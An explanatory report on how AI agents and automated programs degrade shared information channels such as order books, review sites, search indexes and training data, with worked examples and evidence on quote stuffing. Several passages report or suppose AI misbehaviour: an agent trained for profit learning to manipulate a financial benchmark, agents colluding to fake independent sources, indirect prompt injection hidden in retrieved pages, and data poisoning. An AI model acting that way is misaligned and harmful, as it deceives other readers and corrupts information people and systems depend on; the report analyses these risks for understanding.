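# How AI agents degrade the shared information channels that other automated systems depend on

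## Shared information channels and how agents damage them

A trading program can send a stock exchange many thousands of orders in a few seconds and cancel nearly all of them before another trader accepts them. The exchange's computers have to process every message, and so do other firms' programs, which read the exchange's data feed to set their own prices. Those programs fall behind, and they either trade on prices that have already changed or stop trading until they catch up. The flooding program harms them through the order book, the exchange's live list of offers to buy and sell, which they all read. It does this without buying anything from them or breaking into their machines. Traders call the practice quote stuffing, and economists have looked for its effects in trading records.

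An order book is a *shared information channel*, a source that many parties can write to or influence and that many systems read to make decisions. An automated system that relies on such a source for its decisions is a *dependent system*. The rivals' losses are an *externality*, economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on other people and is not reflected in what the actor pays.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools or acting on outside systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a holiday to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A language model can write out the best travel plan, while an agent checks the weather, buys the tickets and books the hotel. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, acknowledges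 that the boundary is loose. Many of the programs that trade on exchanges are too simple to count as agents, but they can still show how a channel is degraded, because the damage comes from the material that arrives in it, whatever kind of software sent it. They may reveal little about how often AI agents will cause such damage.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025), agents can affect each other either by communicating directly or by modifying a shared environment. Damage to a channel happens through the shared environment. It is hard to trace because the party that causes the damage and the parties harmed by it may have no record of each other.

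It also weakens the usual reasons for restraint. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation in which language models fish a shared lake, graze a shared pasture or manage industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases, though those models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better. An agent that floods a review site it will never consult has even less reason for restraint, because it loses nothing by damaging the site, whereas the simulated fishers lost their own future catch when the lake emptied.

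### Four channels

Any trader with access to an order book can add to it by submitting an order, which states a price, a quantity, and whether to buy or sell. The exchange matches compatible buy and sell orders and publishes every change to the book. Trading programs read the book within fractions of a second and infer how much other people want to buy or sell. An order therefore carries information even if nobody trades against it, which is why orders that traders soon cancel can do harm.

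Customers leave star ratings and short reviews on a review site. The site's ranking software usually processes these first, averaging the stars and ranking the products. Shopping assistants then read the averages, the ranking or the review text. The site often has little information about a reviewer beyond an account and perhaps a purchase.

A search index takes in whatever a crawler (a program that follows links and copies pages) finds on the web, so anyone who publishes a page can add to it. People used to search the index by looking through a list of links. With retrieval, a language model fetches documents when someone asks a question and writes an answer from them, and the person may never see the pages.

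People mostly contribute to public training datasets without meaning to. They argue on a forum or correct an encyclopedia article, a crawler copies the page, and a developer filters the copies and trains a model on what remains. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Aldana, Gutermuth and Vrandečić, 2025) argues that today's generative models would not exist without such public material, which also includes digitized newspapers, open-source code and open-access papers. Votes can also shape a dataset. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) notes that the WebText dataset behind OpenAI's GPT models used "karma" scores from the discussion site Reddit to select its content. A model trained on this data answers from what it learned for as long as anyone runs it.

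### The forms of damage

Financial law offers a fairly exact list of ways to damage a channel. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, defines market manipulation in its Article 12. Point 2(c) of that article covers placing, cancelling or modifying orders, and it mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies by name. It separates three means:

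- (i) "disrupting or delaying the functioning of the trading system";
- (ii) making it harder for others "to identify genuine orders", including by orders that cause "overloading or destabilisation of the order book";
- (iii) creating "a false or misleading signal" about supply, demand or price, in particular through orders that start or worsen a trend.

For each of them, it is enough that the conduct is likely to have the result. The orders must also have one of the effects in Article 12(1)(a) or (b): they give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, they hold a price at an artificial level, or they affect the price through some deception. On the plain wording, a program that severely slowed an exchange or cluttered it with orders, but left prices and signals untouched, would not be manipulating the market.

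Article 12(1)(c), on spreading false information through the media, applies where the person knew or ought to have known that the information was false. Article 12(2)(c) does not include this wording, although a trader can escape Article 12(1)(a) by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. The difference matters for software because an operator might honestly not have foreseen what a trading agent would do. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent that researchers trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark.

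Outside finance, the same three means closely correspond to *overload*, *dilution* and *false signals*. The word "overloading" appears in the Regulation's clause on hiding genuine orders, but *overload* here means the damage in clause (i). A flood of messages can cause both kinds of damage.

**Overload** occurs when messages arrive faster than the channel or its readers can process them. It can happen even when every message is true. If a system can handle 100,000 messages a second and receives 150,000 a second for two seconds, 100,000 are left waiting, and the last of them waits a full second. The familiar example outside markets is the denial-of-service attack, in which many machines swamp a website with requests. Schroeder de Witt sees the same dynamic in groups of bots or users that flood voting and moderation systems. Hammond and colleagues worry about a less hostile version, in which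 companies' agents use web services so heavily that few others can reach them.

**Dilution** happens when uninformative entries make informative ones rarer or harder to find, even if nobody is deceived. If 50 useful reviews sit among 950 empty ones, a reader who samples 20 will find one useful review on average. Finding more takes extra work, either reading more reviews or building a filter. Dilution can happen without ill will. Huang and Siddarth point to the Swedish and Cebuano editions of Wikipedia, where bots had written most of the articles, and to the Scots edition, where much of the content was plainly wrong. AI researchers had trained models on Wikipedia assuming that careful humans wrote it.

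The proportion of useful entries also falls when good contributors leave. Huang and Siddarth expect some of this as people ask chatbots questions and stop visiting or repairing the sites the chatbots learned from. *Dilution* is a poor name for this because nobody has added anything, but the effect on the reader is much the same.

A **false signal** is an entry that leads readers to a wrong belief about the world. Examples include invented reviews and spoofing, in which a trader makes demand or supply look larger than it is by placing orders they intend to cancel. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. Every booking system then shows demand that does not exist, and other people's assistants report that no tables are available. If enough assistants do this, they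 also overload the booking sites.

Channels that models learn from need a further category, **data poisoning**, which means placing material in a dataset so that models trained on it learn something false or harmful. Article 12 has no equivalent, presumably because little in an order book lasts. Once a trader cancels a misleading order, the book is accurate again, though others may already have lost money. But a model trained on a false entry keeps the error even after someone deletes the entry, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it.

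Writers on AI use the word "poisoning" more broadly than this report does. Huang and Siddarth apply it to a web full of easily produced, low-quality text, which is mainly dilution. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "poisoned data" for misleading documents that an attacker plants where a retrieval system will find them. In this report that counts as a false signal, because removing the documents repairs the answers. The paper also describes indirect prompt injection, in which a retrieved document contains hidden instructions to the model. This fits the report's categories poorly because an instruction need not assert anything about the world. The attack works only because language models take in facts and commands through the same text.

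### Why automated readers change the stakes

People have stuffed ballot boxes and planted rumours for a very long time. What is different when the readers are programs?

The obvious difference between programs and people is speed. A program acts at once on a strange price that might make a person hesitate or telephone someone, and its action becomes an input for other programs. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US stocks lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research found that fast trading algorithms contributed to the fall but did not cause it.

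Software is cheap to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances, which all share any weakness in how the model reads a source. Content also gets copied, and it changes in the process. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes, and after each rewrite it tried to answer the questions from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite destroyed about 6% of what had survived until then.

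That experiment is only suggestive. The models are old, a request for a funny version encourages the writer to drop details, and a missing answer is a less serious fault than a false one. But the design does capture a real feature of chains of automated rewriting, because no step went back to the original article.

The third change, correlated error, is probably the most important. Suppose 100 systems are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, on average about one is wrong at any given moment, and the other 99 can outvote it or absorb the loss. If all 100 instead rely on a single source that is wrong 1% of the time, the average number of errors is the same, but all 100 are wrong together 1% of the time and none are wrong otherwise. The variance in the number of errors is a hundred times larger. A shared source also makes manipulation easier, because one false entry reaches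 every system with the effort previously needed to reach one.

Systems from different firms may be less independent than they look. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, and those models share much of their training data. Two systems can therefore make the same mistake about a page even if they found the page independently.

Agents may also help shared channels, because automated readers can check information faster than people can. Marchal and colleagues suggest that agents could verify claims at scale and keep knowledge bases up to date, and they note that current research agents already compare findings across several sources and backtrack when those conflict. The value of these comparisons depends on whether the sources are independent. Marchal and colleagues also raise the possibility that agents could collude to produce content that seems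 to come from many independent authors. An automated reader that counts agreeing sources would then assign higher confidence to claims as the channel got worse.

### The "epistemic commons"

AI researchers often use the term *epistemic commons* when discussing these problems, meaning roughly the shared knowledge that everyone draws on. Marchal and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Huang and Siddarth for the term, and Hammond and colleagues cite the same paper when they warn of agents "polluting the epistemic commons". But in that paper the phrase appears only in a quotation from the Consilience Project, which used it in 2021 for the norms, processes and institutions by which a democracy comes to accept certain facts as true. Huang and Siddarth's own terms are "digital commons" and "information commons", which refer to more tangible things: wikis, public code, open images, discussion sites,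 and the underlying cables, standards bodies and software libraries.

Huang and Siddarth took the underlying theory from economics. A common-pool resource is one that is hard to fence off and that people can use up, so individuals may "free-ride on, poison, or otherwise damage" it and leave everyone worse off. The theory fits digital resources imperfectly, because an encyclopedia article does not wear out when people read it. Huang and Siddarth elsewhere call digital goods non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for the next. Heavy or careless use can deplete a narrower set of things, namely server capacity, readers' attention, and the share of entries that deserve belief.

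In the same month, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed a public trust to manage training data. It argued that private developers stand to capture much of the profit from public material "while externalising the harms", including a flood of generated content that lowers the quality of the commons.

Both papers dealt mainly with models that produce text and images. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues applied the concern to agents and counted other agents, as well as humans, among the victims. Their report sorts multi-agent risks into three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, and it discusses damage to shared channels under several of these. It covers overused web services under conflict, market manipulation under information asymmetries, and corrupted news under network effects. By March 2026, Marchal and colleagues were using "epistemic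 commons" to mean the primary sources of ground truth that both humans and agents consult, which is close to a shared information channel as defined here.

These works mostly forecast damage. Huang and Siddarth wrote in 2023 that nobody had studied the risks on their list extensively. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, its announcement of the 2025 study, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Marchal and colleagues likewise offer a scenario, in which an agent told to report on market sentiment scrapes social media and picks up a fictional story about a company's coming collapse. The agent passes the story on as news, other AI systems repeat it, and an agent with access to a brokerage account could then place trades that make the prediction look true.

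## What counts as damage to a channel

Forecasts like these are hard to check without a definition of damage. One usable definition is that an agent damages a channel when its actions make readers' decisions based on the channel worse, or make readers spend more resources, such as money, computing or time, to decide as well as before. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent lied or meant harm, and whether it deserves blame is a separate question.

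"Deciding less well" has an exact meaning in decision theory, and Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets out the standard account. A reader has to choose an action *a*. The payoff *u* depends on the action and on some unknown fact θ, such as whether a product is good. Without a signal, the reader picks the one action with the best average payoff. With a signal *s*, the reader can pick a different action for each thing the signal might show. The value of the signal is the difference:

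V = E{ maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | s) } − maxₐ E(u(a, θ))

Here E is an average over whatever the reader does not know. Subtracting the resources used to read the channel gives its value to that reader. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same quantity and applies it to a best-case reader, which knows exactly how signals relate to the facts and updates its beliefs without error. Real readers often get less. An AI agent can therefore reduce what even the best-case reader could get from a channel, or make actual readers fall further short of that.

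### Fake reviews in numbers

Suppose half the products on a site are good and half are bad. Customers give good products positive reviews 80% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time. A good product is then twice as likely as a bad one to get a positive review, so a shopper who reads one positive review should think the product is 67% likely to be good.

Sellers then post fake positive reviews until half of all reviews are fake. Good products now get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% positive reviews, and bad ones get 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. A positive review therefore favours "good" by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29 to 1, and the chance that a product with a positive review is good falls from 67% to 56%. Negative reviews still favour "bad" by 3 to 1 because none of them are fake, but shoppers see them half as often.

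Suppose a good product is worth £10 more to the shopper than it costs, and a bad one £15 less. Buying without reviews loses £2.50 on average, so a shopper with no reviews buys nothing. A shopper who reads one honest review, and buys only if it is positive, gains 0.5 × 0.8 × £10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × £15 = £1 on average, so the review is worth £1.

Once the fakes arrive, a shopper who knows the share of fakes stops buying, because risking £15 to gain £10 makes sense only at odds better than 1.5 to 1, and a positive review no longer gives those odds. The fakes are dilution for this shopper, who isn't deceived but loses the £1 the reviews were worth. They are a false signal for a naive shopper, who still reads a positive review as 2 to 1, buys, and loses 75p on average, which is worse than never having looked at the site.

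A signal can leave a reader worse off than no signal if the reader has to act on it. The classical result that free information never hurts assumes that the reader can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) gives an example in which a cautious agent, which judges each policy by its worst case, breaks even when it may ignore a signal but is guaranteed only −½ when it must respond to it. A shopping assistant with a fixed rule to buy anything above a certain rating is in much the same position.

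The informed shopper could make up the loss by reading more. With these numbers it takes a little under three times as many reviews to reach the same confidence. If the site labelled the fakes, about twice as many would do, since the shopper would throw half of them away. (Someone who read every review and knew the exact number of fakes could subtract them and lose only time, but knowing the average share is not enough for that.)

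In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) calculate how large this gap can get. They compare "source-aware" learners, who see where each item came from, with "source-blind" learners, who see only the mixture, such as an average rating or a language model's summary. For a yes-or-no question, a source-blind learner can always match a source-aware one with enough data. By their formula, this takes at most about 5 times as much data when the average source is right 75% of the time, and about 100 times as much when it is right 51% of the time.

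The result depends on an assumption that Immorlica and colleagues call "no fake data". It allows useless sources, including the indiscriminate praise in the example, but rules out sources that point away from the truth. If half the sources always tell the truth and the other half always state the opposite, a reader can learn the truth from one labelled report but not from any number of unlabelled ones.

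### Worse for whom?

The £1 depended on the stakes. If a bad product cost the shopper £10 instead of £15, the fakes would cut the value of a review from £2 to £1. For some decisions the loss is zero. One of Liang's exercises concerns a reader who must guess which of two equally likely states is true from reports that are right 75% of the time. A second report has no value to this reader, because if it agrees with the first the guess stands, and if it disagrees the two states are equally likely again and changing the guess wouldn't help. Deleting the second report would not harm this reader, but it might badly harm a reader for whom one wrong guess is much worse than the other.

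*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources without fixing the decision they are used for. One source is more informative than another if anyone, facing any decision, can do at least as well with it. This is equivalent to the worse source being a *garbling* of the better one, meaning that someone could produce it by adding noise to the better one. *Coarse-Graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains the easier direction of this equivalence. A reader who has the better source could add the noise themselves, so having the better source is never a disadvantage. The fake reviews fit this definition, since someone could produce the corrupted set by tossing a coin for each honest review and replacing it with praise on heads.

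Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that for questions with two possible answers, the ordering depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error. A shopper who follows honest reviews rejects 20% of good products and buys 40% of bad ones. If half the reviews are fake, a shopper who wants to keep bad purchases at 40% has to ignore some of the praise at random, and so rejects 49% of good products. The fakes are damage in the strongest sense because they never leave an informed reader better off, whatever the stakes.

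Many changes to a channel can't be ranked this clearly. Suppose reviewers became stricter, so that good products got 50% positive reviews and bad ones 10%. The shopper above would gain, because a review would now be worth £1.75. But for a shopper who stood to gain £15 from a good product and lose only £10 on a bad one, the average gain from shopping with a review would fall from £4 to £3.25. We can therefore ask whether the change harmed a particular group of readers, but it probably makes no sense to ask whether it harmed the channel as a whole. Measuring the information in bits doesn't settle the question either, because Rauh and colleagues construct a source that always carries less information than another, in Claude Shannon's sense, but is still better for certain decisions.

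### Fakes that help the reader

The coin toss in the example did not depend on quality, which fits the condition in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) that a garbling adds the same noise in every state. But sellers usually know whether their product is good, and may post more or fewer fake reviews accordingly. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) showed that this can reverse the conclusion. A forum becomes more informative to consumers if better firms plant more praise, and less informative if worse firms do. In the table, half the reviews of any seller who cheats are fake, and the stakes are £10 and £15 as before.

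| Who posts fakes | Positive reviews (good / bad products) | Odds of "good" after a positive review | Informed shopper's average gain | Naive shopper's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% / 40% | 2 to 1 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| All sellers | 90% / 70% | 1.29 to 1 | £0 | −£0.75 |
| Only sellers of bad products | 80% / 70% | 1.14 to 1 | £0 | −£1.25 |
| Only sellers of good products | 90% / 40% | 2.25 to 1 | £1.50 | £1.50 |

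An invented entry does not by itself prove that a channel is damaged. In the model in *Manipulation through Biased Product Reviews* (Aköz, Arbatli and Celik, 2020), when a good and a bad product sell at the same price, the better firm puts more effort into faking reviews if that price is high relative to what shoppers expect, and the worse firm does if it is low. Shoppers correctly anticipate how much each type of firm will cheat, but they cannot simply subtract the bias because they don't know which type they face.

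However, Dellarocas also found that where honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality and society as a whole would be better off if nobody could manipulate the forum. Firms keep paying for fake praise because readers expect them to and underrate those that don't.

The formula for V treats the channel as fixed, but some writers change what they send in response to their readers. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that extra information can hurt a receiver when the sender is strategic. A before-and-after comparison should therefore wait until both writers and readers have adapted.

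### Harms that are something else

A criminal who breaks into one fund's servers and alters its copy of the price feed has attacked a system rather than damaged a channel. The fund will trade badly, but every other firm still reads the same order book. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a user of the channel with no connection to the target would lose anything.

Instructions hidden in a web page to hijack a visiting agent usually don't count as damage to the channel either, because the page may still be accurate and other readers learn as much from it as before. That could change if such pages became common. Every agent would then have to screen whatever it fetched or avoid unfamiliar sites, and getting the same facts would take more work.

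Honest errors are harder to classify. Some customers in the example sincerely praised bad products, but the 40% already accounts for them, so one more mistaken review doesn't make the channel less reliable than its readers think. If an agent misreads a unit of measurement and posts ten thousand wrong entries, however, entries become more likely to be wrong than readers expect. That damages the channel even if the mistake was innocent.

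Competition does not by itself damage a channel. A seller who cuts prices takes customers from rivals, whose losses are sometimes severe, but the price-comparison site reports the new price correctly and its readers decide as well as before. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) makes the same separation in its model of junk mail by assuming away "business stealing" between firms in one industry, so that messages compete only for the reader's attention.

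Reading without contributing does no damage either, since digital files do not wear out with use. Greco and Floridi (2004) make this point in *The tragedy of the digital commons* against an earlier analysis of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where about 70% of users shared no files. They argue that free riding was a missed opportunity to improve the network but did not destroy it.

### Hard cases

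A market maker continually offers both to buy and to sell a share, earns the small gap between the two prices, and cancels most of its orders. When news moves the price, its old offers remain open for a few milliseconds, and faster traders take them at the outdated price. *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem* (Mavroudis, 2019) describes this practice as sniping. The market maker cancels its old offers to avoid being sniped, which also keeps the order book accurate, because those offers no longer reflect the price at which it wants to trade.

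Mavroudis proposes a different test, a list of properties that a fair exchange should have. These include that orders express honest trading intent and that all participants have equal access to up-to-date data. The market maker's intent was honest, since it was willing to trade on each order while the order stood. Quote stuffing breaches equal access. The reader-based test gives the same answers and is easier to apply, because losses to readers may show up in trading records, while nobody can infer intent from a cancelled order. If a market maker's honest updates came so fast that other firms fell behind, that would still count as overload.

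If a truthful page written to rank highly answers the question as well as the page it pushes down, readers lose nothing, though the other publisher loses the competition. If it displaces a better page, a retrieval system that reads only the top few results will answer less well, even though everything it read was true. Search engines also rank pages by features such as links, which they treat as evidence of quality, and a publisher who manufactures those features makes them weaker evidence. By the reasoning behind Dellarocas's result, though, the ranking could improve if publishers of better pages tried harder to rank highly.

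Accurate reports can damage a channel when too many arrive at once. Suppose 500 residents' AI assistants each report the same burst pipe to a city's fault line, and one reports a gas leak. Staff have time to read only 50 reports, chosen at random, so the chance that they see the gas leak is about 10%. If each fault had been reported once, they would have been certain to see it. Anderson and de Palma treat the readers' attention as common property, because no sender considers the messages it crowds out. They count four losses: the cost of sending messages that nobody reads, the effort of reading unwanted messages, the loss to readers when a welcome message goes unread, and the loss to its sender.

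Each assistant acted helpfully, so the harm isn't visible in any single message. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue more generally in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that components that behave well may not produce a good result together, and that such effects have to be judged across the whole system. The damage also depends on the readers' tools. If the city's software merged duplicate reports with almost no effort, the same 500 messages would do no damage.

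An artist may alter images to spoil unauthorised training. People who look at the pictures see nothing wrong, so the channel is as good as before for them. A developer who scrapes the pictures gets a worse model or has to find and remove them. The same can happen to a researcher who had permission to use the dataset. Under the reader-based test, this is damage, specifically data poisoning.

It seems better to call the artist's alteration damage and to argue separately about whether the artist was justified. If only harm to readers who are entitled to read counted as damage, nobody could say whether a dataset had become less reliable without first settling a copyright dispute. The model has also learned the wrong thing regardless of who was in the right. A visible label would change the case, because a developer could then identify the altered images and leave them out, losing little beyond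 the use of pictures that the artist had refused to provide.

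## The evidence on quote stuffing in stock markets

Stock exchanges are a good place to look for evidence of overload because they keep precise records of the messages they receive. Nasdaq, for instance, timestamps every order, cancellation and trade in billionths of a second. Economists can use these records to compare the minute after a burst of messages with an ordinary minute in the same stock. But they can rarely find out who sent the burst, and the records don't show why it was sent.

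### How a burst slows other traders

A US exchange sells a direct feed that carries every change to its order book. It also sends its best prices to the Securities Information Processor (SIP), which combines them with the best prices from other exchanges into one consolidated feed. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, read the faster direct feeds and work out the best prices themselves instead of relying on the consolidated feed.

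Suppose one of these firms sends an exchange 20,000 orders for a stock within a second and cancels each one a few thousandths of a second later. The exchange has to add each order to its book and then remove it, and it publishes all 40,000 changes. A rival's program reads the changes in sequence, since any of them might move the best price. If a genuine order arrives in the middle of the burst, the program gets to it late. If the burst also moves the best price back and forth, the exchange has to send those changes to the SIP, and the consolidated feed may fall behind too.

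The sender of a burst can benefit from it even though it reads the same feed as its competitors. Nanex, a market-data company that publicised such bursts in 2010, pointed out that a sender can ignore its own orders while its competitors have to process them. The sender also knows when the burst will start and can prepare for it. Even if the burst slows the sender down, it can still win trades if its rival ends up slower. Suppose a firm normally reacts to a price change in 60 microseconds (millionths of a second) and its rival in 50, so the rival always gets the trade. If a burst slows the firm to 80 microseconds and the rival to 200, the firm gets the trade instead.

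Economists call the harm in such a race a *positional externality*, because payoffs depend on rank and one firm can move up only if another moves down. *The Externalities of High Frequency Trading* (Gai, Yao and Ye, 2014) describes the whole speed race in these terms. A firm can improve its rank by buying faster equipment or by slowing everyone else down. If all firms buy faster equipment, they all spend money and stay in the same order.

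*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studied races between traders using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, which show who lost each race as well as who won. It found about one race a minute in each large UK stock, and the most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds. It estimated that around $5 billion a year is at stake in these races across the world's stock markets. The paper did not study quote stuffing, but even a tiny delay could decide who wins a race this short.

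A sender can also profit from outdated prices. Suppose the best prices for a stock rise from $10.00 (to sell) and $10.02 (to buy) to $10.06 and $10.08, but the consolidated feed still carries the old ones. Some private trading venues, known as dark pools, match buyers and sellers at the midpoint of the consolidated prices. A firm with a direct feed can buy there at $10.01 and sell on an exchange at $10.06, and the investor who sold through the dark pool loses the five cents. *Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) calls this latency arbitrage and notes that a flood of orders might create the opportunity.

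Firms do trade on price differences between the feeds. In January 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the trading firm Citadel Securities $22.6 million over two algorithms that handled retail customers' orders. *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017) describes the algorithms' strategy as exploiting differences between prices on the consolidated feed (the SIP) and those on the more accurate direct feeds. The case did not concern quote stuffing, but it suggests that firms can profit from delays in the consolidated feed.

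The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017) defines quote stuffing in Annex III, which lists signals that may indicate market abuse. Point 21 covers floods of orders, cancellations or updates sent to "create uncertainty for other participants", slow their processing and camouflage the sender's own strategy. The annex lists spoofing separately. Slowing other traders is overload, while uncertainty and camouflage are closer to dilution. Because the definition depends on the sender's purpose, economists instead count every burst above some size as quote stuffing, so their totals may include accidents.

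### Nasdaq's six channels

Traders send more messages when prices are volatile, so finding that message bursts and volatility occur together is weak evidence that the bursts cause the volatility. Gai, Yao and Ye got around this problem by using the structure of Nasdaq's direct feed. Nasdaq divided the feed into six channels and assigned each stock to one by the first letter of its ticker symbol. That letter has nothing to do with a company's business, so stocks that share a channel have no obvious economic reason to be busy at the same moments. But a trader who wanted to slow rivals in one stock could flood any other stock in the same channel with messages.

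If traders were quote stuffing, messages about stocks in the same channel should rise and fall together. Gai, Yao and Ye first tested for this with a factor regression, and found that a stock's message flow moved with that of its channel even after accounting for the whole market's. They then compared stocks that are close together in the alphabet but on opposite sides of a channel boundary, and found a discontinuity of 4.74% in how closely message flows moved together. They also found that when a company's new ticker symbol moved its stock to a different channel, messages about the stock began to follow the new channel.

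The ticker changes are probably the most convincing evidence, because the stock and its investors stayed much the same while the channel changed. Some companies change their symbol because of a merger or a new line of business, which would weaken the comparison. Taken together, the results are hard to explain unless sharing a channel matters.

The tests are weaker evidence that anyone was stuffing quotes. Ordinary heavy trading in one stock could congest a channel, and firms that can no longer trust their data may then cancel their orders in all the stocks on that channel. Message flows in those stocks would move together although nobody planned it. The same pattern could arise if a trading firm runs a separate computer for each channel and a fault in one computer affects only that channel's stocks. Congestion would still involve an externality, because traders in one stock would be harming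 traders in another, but the tests don't measure anyone's losses.

Gai, Yao and Ye also examined two technical upgrades that sped up trading on Nasdaq. Afterwards, traders cancelled about 32 orders for every trade, up from 26, and the gap between buying and selling prices did not narrow. One would expect this from a positional race in which all the main competitors speed up together.

### Counting the bursts

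Egginton and colleagues found intense spikes in quoting on US exchanges on every trading day of 2010, and over 74% of listed securities had at least one that year. Most of the spikes were on NYSE, Arca, Nasdaq and BATS. During the spikes, traders placed and cancelled many more orders than usual, and the orders were smaller and lasted less time. Trading also became more expensive and prices more volatile.

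The 74% figure is a better measure of how many stocks had bursts than of how often bursts occurred. A US stock trades for about 98,000 minutes a year, and a spike in any one of those minutes was enough for the stock to be counted.

Gao and Mizrach give a better idea of frequency. They analysed about 7,000 ticker symbols on Nasdaq from 2008 to 2016, leaving out the first and last few minutes of each trading day. They defined high-frequency messages as those linked to an earlier message about the same order within 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). A minute counts as quote stuffing if it meets three conditions:

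- The number of high-frequency cancellations is at least 30 standard deviations above its average for the same stock in the same minute of the previous 22 days. (The standard deviation is a measure of how much the number usually varies.)
- There are at least 500 of these cancellations.
- Reuters published no news story about the stock on that day, the day before or the day after.

By this rule, there were 673 episodes a day in 2008, 783 in 2009, 911 in 2010 and 917 in 2011. The number fell to 664 in 2012 and averaged about 200 a day from 2013 to 2016, 30% of the 2008 level. The number of stocks affected each day rose from 162 in 2008 to 273 in 2011, then fell to an average of 85 in 2013–2016. Gao and Mizrach connect the decline with industry reports that high-frequency trading was losing market share.

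Bursts of buy orders and bursts of sell orders count separately, so one incident can appear twice. Each day had over 5 million combinations of symbol, minute and side of the order book (7,000 × 380 × 2). Even at the peak of 917 episodes, only about one in 5,800 of these combinations had an episode.

Thirty standard deviations is a less demanding threshold than it sounds for quiet stocks. A stock that usually has about 10 cancellations in a given minute, with a standard deviation of 15, reaches it at 460, although the study also requires at least 500 cancellations. A heavily traded stock with an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000 would need 125,000. The study also excludes bursts close to news stories, which removes many of the best-known companies. Apple had more than 100 bursts a year on average from 2008 to 2012, but all of them fell close to a Reuters story. The study is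 therefore mainly about smaller and quieter stocks.

The rule can also miss repeated attacks. Suppose a stock has no cancellations in a certain minute on 21 of the past 22 days and a large burst on the other day. That burst raises the average and the standard deviation so much that a new one in the same minute would have to be about 6.4 times as large to count. If a firm sent identical bursts at the same time every day, only the first would be counted. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline after 2012, since most bursts probably don't recur at the same time each day, but it makes the totals less exact than they look.

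To estimate the harm, Gao and Mizrach compared the minute after each burst with the same minute on the previous day. They measured volatility as the gap between the highest and lowest bid (offer to buy) within the minute. They also measured the *spread*, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling, a cost to anyone who trades immediately. The table gives the 90th percentile of each measure, the level that only a tenth of cases exceeded, in basis points (hundredths of 1%).

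| Exchange | Volatility, previous day | Volatility, after burst | Spread, previous day | Spread, after burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 43.0 | 111.4 | 121.4 | 154.6 |
| NYSE | 32.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 67.4 |
| Arca | 46.6 | 110.8 | 145.6 | 190.2 |
| Amex | 98.9 | 260.6 | 279.9 | 332.1 |

In the median case on Nasdaq, the spread rose from 20.0 to 23.4 basis points. An investor buying $10,000 of stock pays roughly half the spread, so the trading cost would rise from $10.00 to $11.70. The loss is small for one person, but everyone who trades the stock in that minute faces it.

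### Did the bursts cause the harm?

Comparing a stock with itself a day earlier controls for differences between companies and between times of day, but not for other events that affected the stock that day. If a large investor started selling, for example, prices would become more volatile, market makers would widen their spreads, and trading programs would update their orders rapidly. The selling would then have caused both the burst of order updates and the wider spreads, without either causing the other.

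Trading volume is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Gao and Mizrach found that volume rose during bursts, to nearly four times its previous level on Nasdaq at the 90th percentile, whereas it should fall if a burst simply blocked other traders. It rose even in the 98 most extreme episodes, which had more than 100,000 cancellations in a minute. On 11 August 2010, for example, Google's stock had five episodes with over 330,000 cancellations each, or 5,500 a second.

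They suggest that high-frequency firms use the bursts to trade. At the 90th percentile, those firms' share of Nasdaq volume in the stock rose by about 20 percentage points, and across the whole period every 1,000 cancellations were associated with 420 more shares of high-frequency trading. This is consistent with someone profiting when others slow down. But cancellations accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in that trading, and fast firms would also do a larger share of the trading whenever prices moved quickly for some other reason.

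Gao and Mizrach also argue that bursts drive traders away from exchanges, citing the volume reported by dark pools and similar venues, which more than doubled at the 90th percentile. But volume on Nasdaq rose even more in the same comparison, so it isn't clear that traders left the exchanges.

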